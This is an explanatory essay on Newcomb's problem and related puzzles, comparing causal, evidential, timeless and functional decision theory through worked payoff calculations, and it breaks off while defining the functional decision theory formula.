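# Choices That Are Logically Prior to Earlier Events: Timeless, Functional and Updateless Decision Theory, and Which Might Prevail

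## What does it mean for a choice to come logically before an earlier event?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program) should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. In most of the field's problems, everything that matters to the agent lies in the future, and the agent weighs the possible results of each option by how good and how likely they are. Since 1969, though, philosophers have argued about a family of problems in which something that matters has already happened and still seems to depend on what the agent is about to do. In these problems, somebody predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction before the agent chose.

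Two established theories give opposite verdicts on such problems. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what its act would cause, while one that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) considers what its act would be evidence of. The newer timeless, functional and updateless decision theories start from the idea that a choice is the result of reasoning, and that an accurate forecast of the choice depends on the result of that same reasoning, even if the forecaster finished last week. On this view, the choice is *logically prior* to the forecast, although it happens later.

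### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that started the argument, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick asked readers to imagine a being whose power to predict their choices they trusted enormously, perhaps a friendly visitor from a planet with more advanced science. Yudkowsky and Soares give the now standard version, with figures, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

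An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A *predictor*, meaning any person, machine or process that forecasts an agent's choice by modelling how the agent reasons, has already made its forecast and left. Its past forecasts were right 99% of the time. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that the agent would one-box.

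| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The case for taking both is that it pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, as the columns of the table show. An option that does better in every state of the world *dominates* the alternative, and it is hard to see why anyone should choose a dominated option.

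However, whether two-boxing dominates depends on how one defines the table's columns. In a 1974 guest piece for Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column (Gardner, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*), Nozick printed a second table beside the first, with columns for "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing. Neither option pays more in both columns, so the dominance argument no longer applies. To restore it, one has to explain why the comparison should hold fixed the contents of the box rather than the accuracy of the prediction, and much of the later dispute is about which to hold fixed.

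Of the first 148 letters from Gardner's readers that tried to solve the puzzle, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way: in a 2020 survey, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. Both camps expect one-boxers to end up richer. Nozick pointed out that people who argue from dominance expect to get only $1,000, but they take both boxes because they think nothing they can do now would put a million in an empty box.

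Neal spells out conditions that most statements of the problem leave unsaid. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The agent also has plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, since any earlier thinking might have influenced the forecast in the ordinary way. Several of Gardner's correspondents had noticed that this last condition matters. If the predictor was still observing them when they began to consider the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box. If the forecast came first, they would take both, since their deliberation could no longer affect it. These readers assumed that their thinking could matter only if it came before the forecast, and the newer theories reject this assumption.

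### Clock time, causation and logical dependence

Words like "before" and "depends on" can refer to three different relations. The first is order in time, as when the predictor fills the boxes on Monday and the agent chooses on Tuesday. The second is causation, which concerns what would change if someone intervened to alter one thing. Effects normally do not come before their causes, but most of what happens on Monday has no causal effect on most of what happens on Tuesday. The third is logical dependence, which holds between a result and whatever rests on it, regardless of when either occurs.

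Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be almost sure that the other will show 7336 too. The machines may differ in design, no signal passes between them, and it doesn't matter which finishes first, because both displays depend on the same sum. A cosmic ray might disturb a circuit or the observer might misread a digit, but such errors only weaken the connection. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, whether or not one system causes the other.

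Two calculators at opposite ends of the universe would agree even if humans built one and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently built the other. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to answer a sceptic who suspects that the agreement is ordinary causation, since any two calculators on Earth share a long history of arithmetic and engineering that may explain it. The example seems to show that agreement needs no shared history, but it leaves open whether an agent should care about this kind of agreement when it acts.

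Two things can match by coincidence without either depending on the other. Suppose calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the Paris owner had bought a green one instead, the Tokyo one would still be pink. But if a scribe writes down whatever the Paris calculator displays, her note depends causally on the display. It also depends on it subjunctively, because a different output would have meant a different note. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

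In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision procedure, meaning whatever method turns its beliefs and aims into a choice, takes the place of the sum. On Monday the predictor works through a model of that procedure, and on Tuesday the agent runs the procedure itself. If the model is good, they reach the same answer for the same reason that the calculators do. "The choice" can then mean two things. One is a physical event, the agent's hand reaching out on Tuesday, which comes after the filling of the boxes in every sense. The other is the procedure's result for this problem, which has no date, just as the number 7336 has none. People who call a choice logically prior to an earlier event mean this result.

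A good forecasting record, even 99% accuracy, is not enough to show that this relation holds, because two forecasters with equal records could stand in very different relations to the choice. Neal imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian settlers where someone guesses people's choices with 80% accuracy from church membership lists, library loans, bowling scores or restaurant orders. The guesses succeed because people with similar backgrounds tend to think alike. The guesser does not work out what each person will conclude about the two boxes, so would not count as a predictor in the sense used here. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would instead require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and possibly beyond any technology.

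### Logical time

Demski's *Logical Time* describes this order informally. A chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in thought, sees that it ends in defeat several moves later, and leaves the bishop where it is. The lost game never takes place, but the player's actual move depends on how that game came out, so in Demski's terms the player is logically later than the imagined game. An imagined defeat at, say, move thirty can explain what the player does at move twenty-five because the player can work out the defeat without playing the game to that point.

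On this picture, an agent that tries to predict something is trying to get later in logical time than the thing it predicts. Two agents that try to predict each other compete to be later. Being later can be a disadvantage, though, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who works out that the other will go straight has to swerve, so a driver who settles on going straight without trying to predict the other wins. A player of chicken therefore wants to be logically earlier, so that the other player's reasoning has to take the decision as given. One-boxers similarly treat their own decision as something that the predictor's reasoning had to take as given.

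This picture may produce loops, because if two players reason about each other, each is logically later than the other. Demski thinks traditional game theory builds in such a loop, since in a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. He leaves open whether this is a flaw in the models or a real feature of logical time. He does note that the loop is weaker when a predictor doesn't run the agent's whole computation. The prediction could then be wrong, so the agent's actual decision always adds a little information that the prediction lacked.

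Demski keeps the idea of logical time deliberately loose, calling it an "intuition pump" and telling readers not to take it too seriously. He sketches a toy model in which theorems with short proofs come before theorems with long ones, and he suggests that agents might treat a single game as one of a series, though he isn't interested in formalizing logical time separately from logical causality. The idea helps describe who is reasoning about whom, but it doesn't supply a rule for choosing.

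### The two classical rules

CDT and EDT do supply rules, and they share most of their machinery. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome; in Newcomb's problem, dollars can stand in for it. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares write it in a form that suits every theory in the debate:

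EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of getting o in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. Everyone agrees that the agent should choose the act with the highest total, but they disagree about how to construct the hypothetical case.

EDT uses *conditional probability*. The probability of o given a is P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a), or in words, the share of the a-cases that are also o-cases. (An act that the agent is certain it will not take has probability zero, and the formula then has no value.) According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of the book *Rational Decision and Causality*, most philosophers of Nozick's day knew decision theory in this form, from the work of Richard Jeffrey. The rule is:

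EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a]

Here A stands for the agent's act and E for the expected value.

CDT replaces conditioning with *causal intervention*. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the operation step by step. Write the situation as a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its causes. Delete the equation for the act. Put the chosen value in its place, and recompute everything that lies causally downstream. Whatever lies upstream or off to the side keeps the value it had. The usual symbol for this operation is *do*:

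CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a)]

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an example. A sensible person can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. *Given that* she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But *making* her pick up the $1 would not cause such a stranger to appear, and it would leave her $99 worse off.

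Newcomb's problem drives the two rules apart. An agent that follows EDT reasons that, given one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and that, given two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So it takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first figure as $999,000 in one passage, but give $990,000 when they repeat the calculation for an agent that follows their own theory.) The predictor could be much less accurate and one-boxing would still have the higher expected value. With accuracy R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever R is above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Neal doubts this, though he is a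 two-boxer himself, and by the formula one-boxing is still worth $600,000 at that accuracy, compared with $401,000 for two-boxing.

For CDT, Sjölander's equation for the payoff is convenient. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor forecast two-boxing and 0 if not. Then

U = $1,000 × A + $1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

In Sjölander's causal diagram no arrow leads from A to Y, because the forecast precedes the act. Arrows do lead into both of them from the agent's decision theory and from traits such as age and education, and this is why act and forecast tend to match. Intervening on A deletes the equation that tied it to those common causes, and Y stays as it was. Write p for the agent's probability that the opaque box is full:

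One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes. If it expects the box to be full and sets p at 0.99, it compares $990,000 with $991,000. If it realises that the predictor could follow this argument, it sets p near 0.01 and compares about $10,000 with $11,000.

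In this calculation, p comes from the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before taking its observations into account, because the agent has seen nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box. A *policy* is a complete rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. In the standard problem, a policy is just an act. But if both boxes were made of glass, the agent could see either that the million was there or that it was missing, and with two acts available in each case, it would have four policies to choose from. The best policy according to the prior need not contain the act that looks best once the agent has seen the money.

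### No signals from the future

None of these positions requires anything to travel back in time. Nozick, as Neal reports, explicitly set backward influence aside. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent following their theory can know that no physical signal passes from its act to the forecast. *Decision and foreknowledge* reserves the word "foreknowledge" for beliefs about the future that the future events themselves cause, as when the source is a time traveller or a working crystal ball. The predictor in Newcomb's problem instead reasons from evidence that was available on Monday. If it used a crystal ball, the choice would cause the forecast, and an agent that considered only causes would have an ordinary reason to take one box.

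Newcomb himself proposed a variation that shows what is odd about logical dependence. The predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper and leaves it in the opaque box, and the agent receives the million only if the number is prime. The agent's choice then seems to affect whether a number is prime. Nozick answered on behalf of those who believe in backward causation that the choice affects *which* number the predictor wrote, not whether that number is prime. Defenders of logical dependence can borrow this answer, but it works less well for them. If the agent's decision procedure is a fixed function, its output for a given problem is itself a mathematical fact, as unalterable as the primeness of 7, so asking what the predictor would have written had the output been different means asking about an impossibility. Philosophers call such a conditional a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares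 concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT.

A causal decision theorist can grant that the calculators agree, that a good enough model of an agent reaches the agent's own conclusion, and that people who one-box get rich. The theorist will still insist that a reason to act must lie in the difference the act makes, and that on Tuesday the million is either there or not. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that varying the act while holding an accurate forecast of it fixed is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Both sides can accept that the forecast depends logically on the choice, but they disagree about whether that dependence is a reason to act.

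## Why not decide by causes alone, or by evidence alone?

The case for CDT starts from dominance and the fixed past. No act can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever it contains. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box but may not speak. The agent knows that this friend would want her to take both boxes, whether the friend saw the million or nothing. It would be strange to ignore the advice of a well-wisher who knows more than the agent does.

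One-boxers reply with a taunt that has given an argument its name, "Why ain'cha rich?" If two-boxing is so rational, they ask, why do two-boxers leave with $1,000? The philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis answered that rational behaviour is punished in problems of this kind, and James Joyce answered that the predictor rewards irrationality. On this account, the two groups face different options. A typical two-boxer chooses between $1,000 and nothing, and takes the $1,000. A typical one-boxer chooses between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and takes the smaller sum, so she is richer because of what the predictor gave her, not because she chose well.

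Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad rule. Suppose a mind-reader pays a fortune to everyone whose rule is to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would adopt that rule for any other purpose. Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to what people will do, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, however they decide. Anyone who calls one-boxing irrational is also assuming the point in dispute.

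Two-boxers led narrowly in the 2020 survey of philosophers, and they had also led in the 2009 edition, known as the PhilPapers survey. In 2009, 31% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Nearly half gave some other answer, most often that they didn't know the problem well enough.

### The smoking lesion

Causalists' best supporting example is Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem (1980), which has no predictor. In its imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. For everyone else the risk is 1%. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke.

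Gibbard and Harper noticed that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. If smokers have the lesion and non-smokers lack it, then under EDT refraining has an expected value of $990,000 and smoking has an expected value of $11,000. So an agent that follows EDT gives up a harmless pleasure to get good news about something it can't affect, which Lewis called managing the news. If one-boxing is the same mistake, then anyone who would smoke ought to take both boxes.

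Evidentialists usually answer with the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion works by giving people a craving (the "tickle"), an agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. Among people with the craving, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so she may as well smoke. But the same argument leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and many people are drawn to EDT because it favours taking only one.

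Yudkowsky and Soares would rather drop the smoking example. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. The correlation holds only if the agent lives among people who decide differently from her, doesn't know that they do, and doesn't know her own desires.

### Two-boxing without science fiction

Neal repairs the example instead, and then tries to lead one-boxers from it to Newcomb's problem in small steps. In his version everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. The lesion must then act through how people decide, so those who have it tend to reason like causalists and smoke. Since everyone wants to smoke, the desire isn't evidence of the lesion, but choosing to smoke is, so EDT recommends abstaining. Neal thinks one should smoke anyway. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, had called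 a lesion of this kind absurd, because a realistic one would also increase smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and it couldn't do that through their decision rule. In reply, Neal stipulates that there are no such people.

Suppose the agent can pay a small fee to learn whether she has the lesion. Neal argues that an EDT agent would pay and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. John Pollock had made a similar argument about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can take a $500 test for a gene that governs her choice. Since she would take both boxes after either result, he argued, she should take both now and save the fee. Ahmed replied that the test changes the problem, because her act is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns the result. Assuming that this change matters only if she learns something about causes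 would beg the question against EDT.

Neal's next predictor does not study the agent at all. She samples the adults of Toronto, say, and puts the million in everyone's box if most of them are one-boxers and in nobody's if most are two-boxers. Participants know that the majority is 80% but not which way it leans. A Torontonian who considers herself typical can treat her own choice as a sample of one. She starts from even odds, and if she takes one box, her probability that most people do so becomes

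(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But every box has the same contents, so each two-boxer in the city leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer, and the taunt about riches fails completely.

In the last step, the predictor sorts people into categories, as in the town of Norwegians and Italians. The agent doesn't know which of countless shared influences connects her choice to the forecast. Neal argues that if she knew the details, she would see that she should take both boxes, so she should take both even without knowing them. This is the same inference as Pollock's, so an evidentialist can raise Ahmed's objection here too. The scenario also requires that the agent's private knowledge not undermine her trust in the forecast, and Neal checks when this holds. In one example the forecast is 70% accurate overall,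 but someone who knows she belongs to a category with a fifth of the population should expect it to be only about 63% accurate. That is still far above 50.05%, the accuracy above which the two theories give different advice.

When the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail, Neal recommends taking one box, and he thinks CDT does too. The agent can't tell whether it is the real participant or the simulated one. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. At even odds, the expected gain from taking one box rather than two is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. The argument assumes that a good enough simulation is conscious and would care what its original receives. Neal grants that a simulated agent without that concern would have no reason to help, and CDT would favour taking both boxes as usual.

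### What a policy-maker would teach

In the Toronto case, two-boxers do better than their one-boxing neighbours, but a city of one-boxers does better than a city of two-boxers by $999,000 per person. Sjölander also compares whole populations. He imagines a policy-maker who could instil one decision theory in everyone, and asks which theory would yield the highest average payoff. The answer depends on the arrow in his diagram from the agent's decision theory to the forecast.

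Let Δ be the rise in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the policy-maker instils CDT instead of EDT. The CDT population gains $1,000 each from the transparent box and loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average from the opaque one. So CDT does better only if

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor uses only age and schooling, changing decision theory doesn't affect the forecasts, so Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the change shifts the forecasts by more than a tenth of a percentage point, EDT does better. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT in the smoking lesion problem, provided that agents have accurate models and their decision theory affects their payoff only through their actions. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition. Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", whose followers maximise their own modelled payoff rather than the population's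 average, but they also take both boxes and do no better than CDT agents.

The calculation assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for an EDT agent to take one box, and that theories leading to the same act produce the same forecasts. A causalist can accept all of it, because the policy-maker is asking a causal question about the effects of what people are taught before the predictor examines them. The answer doesn't settle what a person should do once the boxes are already full or empty.

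### Death in Damascus

CDT also has problems, including one that Gibbard and Harper made famous. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book based on a perfect prediction of where the man will be. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the man values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. He will die wherever he goes, so he may as well stay and save the money.

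A CDT agent can't settle on this. If it expects to stay, it expects Death in Damascus, and since it holds Death's location fixed when it compares its options, it concludes that it would live in Aleppo. Once it expects to flee, the same reasoning favours Damascus. Joyce proposed that the agent adjust its beliefs until neither city looks better. Let *s* be the probability that it stays, which is also the probability that Death will be in Damascus. Counting the saved $1,000 as a gain, the options are worth

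Stay: (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Flee: *s* × $1,000,000

These are equal when *s* is 0.5005. The agent therefore stays with probability 50.05% and flees with probability 49.95%, and dies in both cases.

Now somebody offers the agent a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, for $1. Letting the coin decide would give the agent a 50% chance of survival. The agent declines because it calculates as if its own location and Death's were independent, and so values its options without the coin at $500,500, the same amount it expects from using the coin. Yet it believes that without the coin it is certain to die. Gibbard and Harper accepted the instability as part of the man's predicament, because whatever he does, he will have reason to wish he had done the other thing. This describes his regret fairly, but it doesn't explain why he should refuse the coin.

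Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed how to exploit the same weakness to take a CDT agent's money in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so the buyer's probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least a half. A CDT buyer therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and pays $1 for it. But the box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and he loses an average of 25 cents that he could have kept by buying neither box.

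A causalist may answer that the buyer chose well given his beliefs about the contents, or that he would never settle on a choice, because as soon as he leans towards one box he expects it to be empty and leans towards the other. Neal supports the second answer by analysing *Newcomb insurance*, a problem in which the agent chooses boxes and then bets on whether the forecast was right. Ahmed uses the same problem to argue that the causalists' complaint that the agent could have done better applies to causalists too. Neal imagines a CDT agent with a button that switches its tentative choice between one box and two, and a hidden timer that makes the current choice final. The agent keeps pressing the button because each choice makes the other look better. The result is effectively random, depending on things like stray thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair.

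If Neal is right, no ordinary seller could forecast such a buyer three times out of four. The defence is weaker if the buyer is a program on a digital computer because, as Neal notes, someone could copy the program, run the copy faster in identical surroundings, and predict the choice perfectly.

### Controlling what one does not cause

EDT avoids the mismatch that Death exposes, because an EDT agent values each act at the payoff it expects if it takes that act. The difference is clearest when an agent plays against its twin. The two sit in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, since nothing it does can affect the twin. If it is 99% sure that the twin will defect, it values cooperating at $10,000, even when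 it knows that the twin is an exact copy and that if it cooperates, it will get $1,000,000.

Some opponents of CDT conclude that an agent can *control* things it does not cause. Suppose the twins are deterministic programs with exactly the same inputs, and each has a whiteboard. Whatever one twin writes on its board, the other writes too, even if they try to make the boards differ. They compare this with ordinary control over the future. In a deterministic world, the future is as fixed as the past, and decisions don't change it. People control the future only in the sense that their decisions settle what it was always going to be. In that sense, an agent also settles what its copy writes, and what was going to follow from the state in which both programs started. If settling the future counts as control, it is hard to say why settling these things does not.

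A causalist will say that the copying is a common cause of both messages, and that "control" is a misleading word for a correlation. The copy can equally be said to control the agent, which is a problem if control is supposed to run in one direction. The argument is also most persuasive when the match is exact. When the agent acts on a whim, someone who merely resembles it won't do the same, and it is much less clear that the agent settles anything about what that person does.

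### XOR blackmail

EDT does not distinguish between these kinds of correlation, and a blackmailer can exploit that. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Benja Fallenstein, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if he sent a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if exactly one of two things holds (a condition logicians call XOR): the house is sound and she would pay, or the house has termites and she would refuse. The letter explains all this. If the predictor never errs, there are four cases.

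| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the letter arrives and she follows EDT. Given that she pays, the house is certainly sound and she loses $1,000. Given that she refuses, the house certainly has termites and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. The refuser does at least as well as the payer in each column of the table, and $1,000 better in the first. A CDT agent refuses, because any infestation came before its choice.

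The tickle defence doesn't help here, because the homeowner will still pay even if she knows her own desires and decision rule perfectly, and even if she knows that she is about to pay. Among all homeowners, those disposed to pay lose more. An evidentialist might point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay always have sound houses, but this is because being disposed to pay determines which houses the letter goes to. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore depends on which people are counted. Before any letter came, an EDT agent would prefer to be someone who refuses.

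In a second example, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she will then have to pay $1,000 for a check-up. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has struck her. An EDT agent with that belief takes the $1, which makes the belief true.

### Is a predictor different from a lesion?

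A third theory would have to take into account the correlation between an act and a forecast of it, as EDT does, but ignore the correlation between an act and a lesion, as CDT does. In XOR blackmail it would have to do both, because how the homeowner would respond to the letter makes a difference to whether it arrives but not to whether the house has termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem because the predictor models the agent to work out what it will decide, and the lesion does not. They add that even a CDT agent would accept a binding promise to take one box if offered it before the forecast, but would refuse a binding promise not to smoke. This shows that the problems differ before the forecast, though a causalist can deny that they still differ afterwards, when the agent has to choose.

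Practice runs also distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem. An agent could play Newcomb's problem many times with toy money, choosing on a whim, and a good enough predictor would predict every choice. The presence of the lesion would not track the agent's choices in this way. If half of all people were born with the lesion, and the agent lived a thousand lives and never smoked, then either the correlation between smoking and the lesion would break down, or the agent would somehow have the power to be born without the lesion.

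Gibbard and Harper deny that the distinction matters. In both problems, a process that the act cannot affect determines whether the agent gets the $1,000,000, and the agent then chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. They conclude that a consistent agent either smokes and takes both boxes or refrains from smoking and takes one box. Neal sees no relevant difference between a lesion and a predictor who uses categories. Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion need not conflict with his view, because a forecast based on bowling scores contains no model of the agent's reasoning and would also fail the practice test.

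Neal disagrees more sharply with Yudkowsky and Soares about a predictor that models the agent's reasoning accurately without creating anything conscious. The agent can then be sure that it is standing in front of the real boxes, so Neal's causal argument for taking one box no longer applies. He would take both, as he would if the forecast were made from categories. Yudkowsky and Soares would take one, because the forecast still depends on what the agent's reasoning concludes, whether or not the model is conscious.

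## How do timeless and functional decision theory choose?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) gives a rule for choosing that treats a predictor differently from a lesion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlined it in a blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and described it at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). An agent that follows TDT chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, and so also the output of every copy or simulation of that computation.

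Yudkowsky uses "computation" to mean a procedure with all its inputs filled in. For example, 678 × 987 is a computation, and its result is the same everywhere, while multiplication in general is an algorithm whose result depends on the numbers being multiplied.

### A node for the computation

Ordinary causal diagrams don't include such a result, and Yudkowsky uses a pair of calculators to show that they should. One calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both machines, transistor by transistor, but hasn't worked out the answer, which she knows is either 669,186 or 669,168. In a standard causal diagram, two events that don't influence each other can correlate only through shared causes, and the correlation should disappear for anyone who fully knows the state of those causes. This observer does, so according to the diagram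 the two displays are independent, like separate coin tosses, and the chance that both will show 669,186 is 25%. The correct figure is 50%, because the displays will agree.

Bets show the mistake. The observer might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, or $1 for one that wins $10 if the Neptunian calculator shows 669,168. But she wouldn't pay even ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen.

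Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but anyone who reads one display learns its value and so knows what the other will show. The node represents a person's uncertainty about the arithmetic, which behaves much like uncertainty about a hidden cause. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the product exists in a Platonic realm and physically acts on the displays.

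The agent's own decision gets a node of the same kind. Suppose Andy's mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy, presents the copy with Newcomb's problem, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice. An ordinary causal diagram has arrows from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to both choices, and another from the copy's choice to the box. Yudkowsky adds a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to Andy's choice and the copy's.

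A CDT agent in Andy's place intervenes on its physical act, which leaves the copy's choice alone. A TDT agent intervenes on the new node, so both choices change together. In the notation used earlier for expected utility, the rule in the 2009 post is:

TDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(this computation yields a ↪ o | rest of the universe) × U(o)

If the computation yields one-boxing, the copy takes one box, the predictor fills that box, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If it yields two-boxing, Andy gets $1,000. The computation therefore yields one-boxing in both the copy and Andy.

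Yudkowsky argues that CDT agents already reason this way about everyone else. Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. When the next player takes one box, Bob confidently predicts that it will contain the million. But on his own turn, he cuts the link between choice and forecast, abandoning a diagram that has worked a thousand times. Bob can answer that predicting and deciding are different tasks. Yudkowsky himself says that someone can use these diagrams to assign probabilities without adopting his rule for acting on them.

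The predictor can forecast Andy's choice without running an exact copy of his reasoning. When the young Gauss was told to add the numbers from 1 to 100, he saw at once that the answer was 5050, and a predictor might find a similar shortcut through Andy's reasoning. It could also ignore details that don't affect his choice, like the colour of the walls. If the predictor's method provably gives Andy's answer, a single node can represent both computations. If the method is only very likely to give his answer, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability of error. He admits that his reasons for this approach are somewhat ad hoc.

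### Telling a predictor from a lesion

Anyone drawing such a diagram has to know which events should get an arrow from the decision node. Nozick challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases in which the act is merely a symptom of something bad. Yudkowsky answers by asking whether even a CDT agent would commit in advance to a choice, as it would to taking one box.

His comparison case resembles the smoking lesion. People with a certain gene are prone to fatal throat abscesses, and they also tend to chew gum, which protects them. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A CDT agent would have no reason to give up gum in advance, since it would lose the protection without changing its genes.

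However, the test is about ordinary causes, so it works only when the agent could have bound itself before the predictor looked. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) allow for predictions made before the agent was born. Nothing the agent resolved could have influenced such a prediction, but they would still count it as depending on the agent's decision if the predictor had worked out how the agent would reason. So passing the test is good evidence of logical dependence, but failing it doesn't rule it out.

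In Yudkowsky's diagram of the gum problem, the gene influences people's choices by determining which of two decision computations they run. It can't change what either computation outputs, any more than it could change the product of 678 and 987. If the carriers' computation output "no gum", all carriers would stop chewing. Abstaining would then no longer be a sign of good genes, and more carriers would die. A TDT agent therefore chews gum and takes one box.

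### The functional rule

Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, also intervenes on a computation. It relies on subjunctive dependence, the relation between two calculators that give the same answer because they compute the same function. To compare two acts, an FDT agent imagines changing the output of its decision function and everything that depends subjunctively on that output, while holding everything else fixed. Soares and Levinstein describe this as intervening on the algorithm rather than the action.

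Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- *a* is one of the acts open to the agent, and "argmax over a" picks out the act for which the expression after it is highest.
- *P* is the agent's probability distribution over everything in its model of the world, including the results of calculations it hasn't done.
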